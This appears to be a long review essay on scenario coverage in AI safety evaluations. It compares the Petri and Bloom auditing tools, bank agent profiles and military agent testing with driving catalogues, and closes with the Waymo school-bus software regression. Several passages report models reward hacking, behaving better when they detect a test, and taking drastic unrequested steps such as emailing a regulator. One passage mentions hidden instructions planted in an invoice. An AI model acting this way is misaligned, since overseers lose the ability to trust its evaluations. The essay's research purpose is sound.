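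In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts that Petri had flagged because the target seemed to suspect a test. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all dimensions at once. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different developers and measured their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges reached a moderate 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behavior. Judges can agree with each other and still all differ from people.

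The choice of auditor and the material it is given can affect scores more than the choice of judge. Slater and colleagues ran 20 audits for almost every combination of auditor, target and background material. One behavior they tested was reward hacking, defined here as a coding agent using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. When they gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they gave it transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark, the score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of the same increase. The targets were the same throughout, so a Petri score describes a target together with an auditor and its instructions.

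### Where the list comes from

Petri's seeds come mainly from brainstorming. Anthropic's researchers say they spend most of their time listing a wide range of possible behaviors and situations, drawn from real incidents, other safety research and talks with colleagues. They discard ideas that seem redundant or unclear and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. They also invite outsiders to contribute seeds. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it favors situations where some existing model already does something interesting.

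Ten of Bloom's 21 behaviors are the quirks from the validation experiment. Researchers had devised these quirks to see whether auditing tools could find them, which is why the list includes an AI that becomes defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Nobody derived the list from an analysis of how people use language models or of which failures do the most harm.

Neither Petri nor Bloom reports its scenario coverage as a share of any total. Anthropic wrote that Petri's original 111 seeds were too few to explore many edge cases, but it had no total to compare them with. The table compares both tools with a catalogue of driving scenarios.

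| | Driving catalogue | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | A written ODD | None declared | One behavior, usually without conditions of use |
| Scenario parameters | Ranges and fixed values, such as a 12-metre gap | Free text that the auditor fills in | Free text, with optional variations |
| Pass criterion | A required result for each test case | Scores from 1 to 10, without a pass mark | A score of 7 or more counts as the behavior |
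| Denominator | Tags and categories, moments or road users | The seeds someone wrote | The conversations in the suite |

Gaps in coverage are hard to see without a declared domain. If a car is allowed to drive at night, an engineer who finds no night scenarios knows that something is missing. But someone who finds no Petri seed about a pharmacist's assistant cannot tell whether that is a gap, because nobody has stated that the model should work in pharmacies. There are proposals to give AI agents an operating domain, which would specify where they should work.

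Free text also makes a scenario hard to repeat. A driving test can repeat a cut-in by using the same speeds and the same 12-metre gap, but two audits from the same seed may differ in the user, the tools and the course of the conversation. If a new version of a model scores worse, the auditor may just have done a better job of drawing out bad behaviour. Bloom can fix the exact wording of tests with one question and one answer, but not of longer ones.

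It is also harder to tell whether a seed was exercised than whether another car cut in during a driving simulation. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, it moved the honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave) later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material. Some target models then took fewer unrequested actions, and the transcripts suggested that they had missed or ignored the opportunity. A low score can therefore mean that a model declined to misbehave or that it missed the opportunity. A suite could run all 181 seeds and still produce far fewer than 181 of the intended situations.

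Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores, because they depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model deceives the user in 5 of 181 conversations, or 2.8%. If researchers add 70 seeds that give the model no reason to deceive, the rate falls to 2.0%, although the model is the same. Comparing models on the same seeds is safer.

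Bloom's rate has a clearer meaning, but only for scenarios like those Bloom writes. If 100 independent conversations show no cases of the behavior, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3%. Bloom's conversations may not be independent, though. With its diversity setting at 0.2, the original Bloom builds a suite of 50 from ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. If variations of one scenario always turned out alike, the suite would amount to only ten independent tests, and the upper limit after finding no cases would rise from about 6% to about 26%.

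### Earlier grids

Researchers had tried before to define the full range of cases such tests should cover. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid for testing language software. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, and its columns are three types of test: simple cases the software must get right, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, software that rates how positive a text is should give an airline complaint the same rating when one city's name is replaced with another. Testers can use the empty cells to decide which tests to write next. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

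*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which crossed 16 core scenarios with seven metrics, such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity. HELM filled 98 of the 112 cells in this grid, or 87.5%, and the researchers reported that figure. Before HELM, developers had tested the 30 models in the study on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios. A grid like this shows omissions only within the rows and columns that somebody chose. HELM's scenarios were mostly tasks such as answering questions and summarizing news, and none of them would cover an agent that deletes a customer's files.

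Neuron coverage, which also appears in the 2025 review of driving metrics, avoids having to choose scenarios by counting activated units inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure. It resembles code coverage and is easy to raise, but Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that it predicts faults poorly. The test suites they generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

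### Scenarios that come easily to a model

A generated suite can be large and still narrow, because the model that writes it keeps producing the same kinds of tests. Gupta and colleagues saw this when they had different models write 100 questions each to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that ask for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to write questions about policy. Grok's questions leaned toward the Democrats more than the other models' did, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. Cultural questions were nearly absent under every setting the researchers tried. Using several models would even out some of these differences but would not add the kinds of questions that all of them rarely write.

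There is reason to expect test suites built with language models to share gaps in scenario coverage. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's answers.

Bloom uses a meta-judge to rate how varied a suite is. Across six suites generated with different diversity settings, the ratings followed the settings closely. The ratings can detect repetition but not missing topics, since a suite of varied questions about taxes, immigration and foreign policy may look diverse even with no questions about culture.

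Other researchers compare the generated material with an outside reference. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a paper on simulated people, places real people's responses in a mathematical space and draws a neighbourhood around each. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person. The denominator comes from real data, but the measure can still mislead. In one example, simulated people who all lay along a single line reached a coverage of 0.89. For test suites, the reference could be records of how people use a model.

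Failures can also serve as the reference. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) groups failures into clusters and counts the share of clusters that a test method reaches. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) counts the tasks in which an agent fails at least once. Repeating the same kind of conversation soon stopped adding new failing tasks, but branching conversations and deliberately varying the simulated user's replies kept finding more. Both measures can compare two ways of generating tests, but they cannot count failures that no method has found.

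Requiring scenarios to be plausible can narrow coverage further. In one comparison in *Persona Generators* (2026), the method whose simulated people seemed most plausible reached only 15.7% coverage, because bland responses are easy to believe. Petri's users face a similar trade-off between realism and coverage, though they need realistic scenarios for a different reason.

### Models that recognize a test

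A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to a December news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

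In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows what Fable 5.2 does when told about a test, which is different from noticing one unprompted. Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on the benchmark peralice's group was developing, about 10% of runs, did not carry over to a flawed task that peralice tried from another benchmark, where it also cheated.

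Testers have responded by making scenarios more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a filter that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. The filter and rewritten seeds together cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. Some clues that a scenario is a test have to stay, because a seed about abuse of power must give the target unusual power.

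To measure how realistic an audit is, researchers show the target one audit transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target picks the audit, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, goes further by running the target inside the real software used to deploy it, such as the coding agent Claude Code.

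Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish along with a second method, in which a copy of the target criticizes the auditor's drafts and picks the most realistic one. The second method raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tasks, the two methods together did better than either alone. The strongest models in the study could still tell most audits from real use when asked. This test is severe because a model that can pick the audit out of a pair may not suspect anything in an ordinary conversation.

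Making the audits more realistic also changed what they tested. Ordinary audits tended to make harmful requests bluntly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work assigned by a believable employer, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits because they lacked the dramatic setups that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. For all four targets, the realistic audits also drifted further from their seeds, so testers who want realism get less control over which situations they cover. With the same amount of compute, longer audits with many branches brought out more bad behavior, but in less realistic conversations.

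OpenAI has tried starting from real conversations instead. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model to preview its behavior in realistic contexts. For kinds of bad behavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The new model also suspected it was being tested about as rarely in these replays as in actual use. Outside testers lack OpenAI's records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at public conversations as a substitute.

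Replay gives a test suite situations at their natural frequency, much as traffic recordings do for a driving catalogue. It is a poor way to find rare failures, so testers still need invented scenarios for those. The replayed conversations also come from users of an earlier model, so they leave out anything people will start doing only once the new model is available.

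## Defining an operating domain for AI agents

A test suite built with Petri or Bloom has no declared domain to measure its coverage against. This matters more for agents, which can move money or delete files as well as answer questions. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no standard for how thoroughly to test an agent is widely accepted, so developers rely on judgments that vary by project. Safety engineers would start by writing down where the agent is supposed to work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general, with new attributes in place of road types and weather. Other researchers have developed a version for banks and examined whether the idea could work in military command.

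### A claim about one agent in one bank

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank write a profile for each of its agents, stating the limits within which the agent is reliable. The proposal is a draft without test results from a working group of MLCommons, a nonprofit. It responds partly to a gap in American supervision, since the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their model risk guidance in April 2026.

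A profile describes one deployment, because the same product poses different risks in a sandbox and with access to live accounts. It has four parts:

- The autonomy tier runs from T0, where the agent only reads and suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits.
- The ODD covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate uses, such as mortgage origination, and the researchers expect the list to grow.
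- The permitted and prohibited actions come from twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard the actions are to undo. Reading a file has no side effects, while a payment is irreversible.
- The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps, spending caps and logs.

Driving standards concentrate on the operational design domain (ODD), but Hsu and colleagues think agents need a definition with more than one part, because they can do far more than carry passengers between two points.

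Each part leads to tests that the agent can fail. At tier T2, for example, a person must approve every material action. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its settings require approval. Testers can also slip in harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. Some conditions are "floors", meaning good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing them. For example, an agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions must not invent facts, however good its average report is.

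### Testing a payment limit

One of the draft's examples is a payment agent that can complete a standard transfer but must pause and seek approval when the amount exceeds its authority. A suite of ordinary transfers would establish that the agent can pay people and leave the limit untested. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a balanced set of scenario classes. If the limit were $10,000, the classes might produce tests like these:

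| Scenario class | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Routine and difficult work | Pay a $400 invoice, then one with three currencies |
| Cases near or outside the boundary | Pay $10,000, then $10,001 |
| Attempts to induce a prohibited action | A manager asks for two payments of $9,000 to avoid the limit |
| Tool, data or network failure | The approval system goes offline |
| Unclear or conflicting instructions | The invoice and the order give different amounts |
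| Hidden instructions in outside material | An invoice for $15,000 contains the words "already approved" |
| Outdated data | The agent has an old copy of the limit, which is now $5,000 |
| Delayed handoff to a person | The approver answers six hours later |
| Failure between agents | Another agent passes on the request without the amount |
| Safe pause and recovery | The agent stops halfway through a batch and must not pay anyone twice |

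A coverage record then lists which operating conditions, actions, possible consequences, evaluation methods and safeguards the tests covered, and which they did not. For this agent, it might list domestic payments, overpayment and the approval step as tested, and foreign payments, double payment and the emergency stop as untested. Someone deciding whether to let the agent pay foreign suppliers would know that its good test results do not apply to those payments.

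The record is a list, without a formula like those for driving databases. The draft does not specify how many scenarios each entry needs or which entries to combine, so a suite could fill the entries for large payments and for hidden instructions without ever testing the two together. Hsu and colleagues call for repeated tests because agents can respond differently to the same task, but they leave the number of runs as a research question.

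Other researchers do calculate coverage as a fraction. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents, permitted tools, restricted tools and handoffs between agents that the tests have exercised. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures the share of an agent's documented behaviors that valid tests cover.

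Current test suites leave large gaps by such measures. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) counts the decisions in the harness, the ordinary software around the model, that depend on the model. Existing tests exercised every outcome for 15 of 30 policy guards, the best result for any kind of decision in the study. If the payment limit were such a guard, testing one amount below it and one above would fully cover it. The gaps were larger where a test had to recreate a situation that develops while the agent works.

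### Generating scenarios from rules

Once a domain is in writing, software can derive scenarios from it. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) start from an ontology, a formal description of a business domain with its roles, regulations and performance measures. For each regulation, their method creates one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. If the rule has a threshold, such as the US requirement to report transactions above $10,000, the method adds cases just above and just below it. Coverage is the share of regulations that at least one scenario tests. A trial in finance, insurance and healthcare measured suites of 30 scenarios against a checklist of 25 legal requirements. Suites from the ontology covered 48.3% on average, compared with 33.1% for suites that combined invented users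 with types of situation. Suites from a prompt naming only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, and those from a prompt with excerpts from the ontology about 45%. The ontology's lead over these two was not statistically significant, and its suites did not detect more planted faults.

That is modest support for the method, and the researchers' own certificate would require 95% coverage. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist. A regulation missing from the ontology produces no scenarios, so the gap can go unnoticed.

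GRADUS, a task-generation system by Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to list the actions in a fixed environment, the conditions on each and the possible outcomes. In an airline's booking system, for example, a request to cancel might lead to a refund or a refusal. GRADUS records which pairs of policy and outcome its tasks have used and gives the model this record to guide new tasks. On airline and retail tasks, it found 1.4 to 2.9 times as many distinct pairs as other methods, whose coverage leveled off. Its main purpose is to make training data, but the researchers also used it to build harder tests. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on airline tasks fell from 88% to 52%. Part of that drop resulted from keeping only tasks that this model solved in at most five of eight attempts, but models not used in the selection also did worse. The method needs an environment with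 explicit policies and outcomes that software can check, which a booking system has but a general-purpose assistant usually lacks.

### Eight assumptions behind a test

Military command is a harder setting, with incomplete information and an enemy trying to mislead the system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 documented testing practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system tested. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

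| What testing assumes | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behavior into classes and sample each | Two troop reassignments look alike, but one leaves the main attack exposed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after certification |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
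| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Three agents write sound plans that assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can judge them |

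These arguments are based on how agents work rather than on new tests, and classified programs may already deal with some of the problems. Cited experiments support some of the assumptions. In one, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testing each model separately would have missed most of that risk.

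Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave, because the inference from test results to behavior in the field is too weak, even when the results are sound. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods for supporting them mature. Testers could judge the agent's whole course of action instead of its final answer, have software check the most consequential actions against written rules, and measure how much behavior varies from run to run.

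A bounded mission envelope, the narrower claim closest to an operational design domain, limits trust in an agent to a specific role, such as advising or planning, in a stated context. For example, an agent might propose how to move supply units within one region but have no authority over combat units. Testers would sample situations from the envelope and report coverage against it, which gives them a denominator for coverage that they lack with open-ended agents.

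Richard and colleagues take this idea from automated driving but see two obstacles to applying it to military operations. Engineers can list road classes, weather and speeds in advance, but a military operation is hard to describe this way. An enemy will also look for situations that the envelope leaves out. Banks face a milder form of the second problem, because a fraudster who learns of the payment agent's $10,000 limit can send invoices for $9,900.

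### Conditions of the agent's own making

An agent chooses much of what it will face next, whereas a car has some influence on the traffic around it but none on the weather. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships and decides which ships and aircraft to ask for data. If testers weaken the radar signal to see how accuracy suffers, the agent may switch to acoustic sensors. The test then changes both the radar and the agent's other sources, making it hard to tell which change affected the result. The material an agent retrieves can also contain instructions that the agent then follows, as with the invoice marked "already approved".

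The number of possible action sequences also grows with every step. An agent that makes eight tool calls, choosing from ten tools each time, can follow 100 million sequences, before counting the inputs it gives each tool.

Counting tools instead of sequences keeps the set small. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools used in tests divided by the number available, so tests that use 3 of 10 tools have 30% coverage. A tool counts as used even if the tests make only one trivial call to it. If the agent gains two tools after release, the same tests cover 3 of 12, or 25%. The payment company Stripe's internal platform connects an agent to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues note that on platforms like this, the available tools depend on the session. Tool coverage would therefore need a new denominator for each session.

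For these platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile that sets a ceiling. The ceiling is a claim that no session can exceed a stated level of autonomy without a defined check, use action classes outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorized context. Software has to enforce these limits, and testers try to break them. One session that breaks any of them refutes the claim and voids the profile of every agent that relies on it. The ceiling does not show whether any agent does its work well.

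The comparison with driving therefore holds better for an agent's limits than for its conduct within them. If the bank's payment software rejects any unapproved transfer above $10,000, testers can check that rule without knowing how the agent arrived at the transfer. But they have no list of the ways it might send $9,000 to the wrong supplier. Some limits also depend on the agent's judgment. A market-research agent is supposed to refuse to handle margin calls (demands for more collateral), but first it has to recognize that the request is outside its domain.

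### When evidence expires

A profile lists the changes that void it, such as new kinds of action, wider access or a model update that could alter tested behavior. If the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. The two worked examples in the draft also expire after a month, even if none of the listed changes has occurred.

Richard and colleagues explain why a list of declared changes is insufficient. Their maritime agent keeps its picture of the sea from one watch to the next and stores its own inferences alongside observations without distinguishing them. On Monday it might infer from a ship's slow speed that it is fishing. On Thursday a new officer could read this as an observation, and the agent could use it when deciding where to look next. The model, software and settings are the same as during testing, so nothing triggers a new test, even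 though the agent now uses information that was absent then. Experiments on agents with memory have found that stored material can change their behavior. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested state, but the crews need a picture that carries over between watches.

The list of changes in the bank profile does not mention accumulated memory, so often only the monthly expiry would force a retest. The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose has a similar weakness, because it lapses only when the code, the model version or the ontology changes, or when its time runs out.

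When testers cannot produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues want defined conditions for when the old evidence expires and someone assigned responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. They describe both only in general terms. For the maritime agent, the evidence might expire after two weeks, or earlier if the agent's behavior differs too much from what testers saw. A named officer would then have to order a retest, restrict the agent or withdraw it. Without someone responsible, the agent could stay in service on expired evidence.

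One way to measure how an agent's behavior has changed since certification is to keep a frozen copy of the certified version, feed it a sample of live inputs, and compare its behavior with the deployed agent's. Someone has to judge any difference, because it may be harmful or it may be what the agent was supposed to learn. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, which is a reason to keep the frozen copy. How much change should trigger a retest is unknown, and Richard and colleagues call this calibration a primary unresolved issue.

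### The price of a narrow domain

The draft's example profiles illustrate how much a bank might have to exclude. One agent investigates problems with payments. It can read, analyze, draft and write internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank, so a person has to make every corrective payment. Another agent reviews alerts about possible money laundering. Its profile covers two patterns, splitting up sums to avoid reporting rules and moving money rapidly between accounts. It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based laundering, complex shell companies and other jurisdictions. An analyst must approve every recommendation, and the profile is valid for at most a month. Nobody has yet measured how much effort these profiles require. Hsu and colleagues plan to record it in pilots and allow for stopping if the profiles take too much effort or do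 not help with decisions.

A narrow domain can also permit more autonomy. The draft's example of the highest tier is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds but can act only under preset rules. Such rules suit fraud detection but would work badly for a research assistant, which is useful in large part because it can handle requests that nobody listed in advance. For such an agent, a bank can keep the domain broad and have people approve the important steps, but this takes their time and works only while they review carefully.

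Narrowing the domain also makes high coverage easier to reach, since a bank can exclude whatever it has not tested. If 40% of laundering alerts involve excluded patterns, an agent with full coverage of its domain can help with at most 60% of alerts. The bank therefore needs to report both coverage and the share of real work that falls inside the domain. That share can shrink without any change to the agent, for example when criminals switch to a pattern that its profile excludes.

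## Waymo and the school buses: a software release that broke tested behavior

An update can change a system's behavior in situations its developers never meant to affect. After Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released new driving software in August 2025, its cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Texas, where most of the known incidents happened, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals.

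Waymo's engineers built and released every version in this case as a software update, so they could test each one before it carried passengers. The cars did not learn this behavior on the road. The public record does not show which scenarios the engineers tested. Waymo may have had no suitable school-bus test, or the faulty version may have passed the one it had.

### A car in the way

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. An older feature of the software kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August left that feature in place but changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school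 bus as blocking it, and the older feature then made the car drive on. Waymo says this had not happened with earlier releases.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the event, but the company linked it to the fault only later. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove across its front and down its other side while children were getting off. It is unclear from the filings whether this was the same event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened, since Waymo's cars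 were driving about two million miles a week.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often, and found the fault. They wrote a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule, to make the cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". In December, the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no further work on the cars, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

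### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these five cars may still have had the old software, since the installation took until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials knew of at least three incidents after that date.

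In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for testing, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo brought two cars. It said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests Waymo was also checking how well its cars recognize a bus's signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall report.

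The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was coming toward a school bus in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a person who advises Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, one of them behind the Waymo car. There was no crash. The district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs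 route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

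Without that total, the word "most" is hard to interpret. Waymo finished installing the hotfix about nine weeks after widely deploying the faulty release, and the query came almost a year later. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from about 2.2 a week to 0.6.

The later incidents may also have other causes. A hotfix to the car's software could not correct a wrong answer from Michigan, and a release after November could have introduced a new fault. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it is open to discussing how recalls should work for software that keeps being updated. The recall covers versions from 20 August up to the one of 5 November, but a judgment on those versions is weak evidence about the software that the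 cars run a year later.

### What a test would have had to catch

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for all its tests and simulations of this behavior and for every relevant change to the system since March 2020. It asked nearly the same questions in a separate investigation, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. The answers are blank in the published copy of Waymo's reply in that investigation.

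A school-bus test could easily miss this fault. If a simulated bus stops with its lights flashing and a car passes the test by stopping too, the faulty cars could pass, because they slowed or stopped before driving on. The test would have to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm. It would also need a bus that the new software mistook for one trying to get by, and a stationary simulated bus might not be enough.

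Engineers can also miss a failure by choosing the wrong tests to repeat. An engineer who has changed the prediction method might rerun only the scenarios in which prediction obviously matters, such as cut-ins and pedestrians at the curb. The engineer would include the school bus scenario only if they knew that the priority-vehicle feature depended on the predictions. Rerunning the whole suite avoids this problem, but it takes longer and helps only if the suite contains the right test. If an earlier release would have passed that test, the August failure was a regression, the kind of loss that the ContinualDrive experiment measures in a driving model.

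A catalogue's coverage figure would have given no warning either, because metrics like TNO's stay the same when only the software changes.

### Miles and school days

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers two ways the behavior could have got past Waymo's checks. If the fault was old, Waymo either did not know about it or did not act until the public complained. If it was new, something went wrong in validation, and Waymo's cars drove the miles it cites as evidence of safety with different software. Waymo's account supports the second possibility. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release, so they drove none of those miles with the new software.

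Miles are also a poor measure of experience with school buses, which stop for children mainly on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo's fleet could drive two million miles in a week of July and encounter hardly any. When classes resume, these encounters become routine within days, even though the software and the written ODD haven't changed. This would sharply raise the exposure term in Op den Camp and de Gelder's risk formula. The 20 August release came around the start of the school year. The filings don't show that Waymo relied on summer driving to check the release, but such driving would have provided little evidence about school buses.

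Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The period up to early November includes the summer break, but also about 20 weeks of classes. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30. The district is well placed to notice violations because all 519 of its buses have had cameras since 2024, as School Transportation News reported. If Waymo's statement is correct and its cars still drive there during school hours, their behavior in Austin has improved a great deal. The statement is weaker evidence about places without such cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing the violations. A car can also pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known event.

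### Better or worse than human drivers

Waymo claimed that the November update had made its cars "better than human drivers in this important area", according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Koopman's rough calculation from early 2026 suggests that Waymo's record with school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse. The two claims cover different periods, because Waymo was describing the updated software and Koopman was assessing the record up to then.

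Neither side has published the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which would settle the matter. The 19 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 1% if Waymo's cars met 1,900 stopped buses over the same period, or 0.1% if they met 19,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the number is not public. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, which shows that human drivers break this law too, but we can't infer their usual rate from one street on one morning.

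In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cites the company's wider record, saying its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. One reader of Koopman's post similarly argued that worse behavior in a few rare situations may be acceptable if there are far fewer deaths and injuries overall. Overall safety is a reasonable basis for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place. An average over all driving can also stay excellent while the cars fail in one uncommon scenario.

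Human drivers and a fleet also respond differently to being caught. Koopman mentions that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. A citation to one Waymo car doesn't change how it drives until engineers release new software. Because every car gets the update, it can correct the whole fleet at once or give every car the same fault.

### The assistant in Michigan

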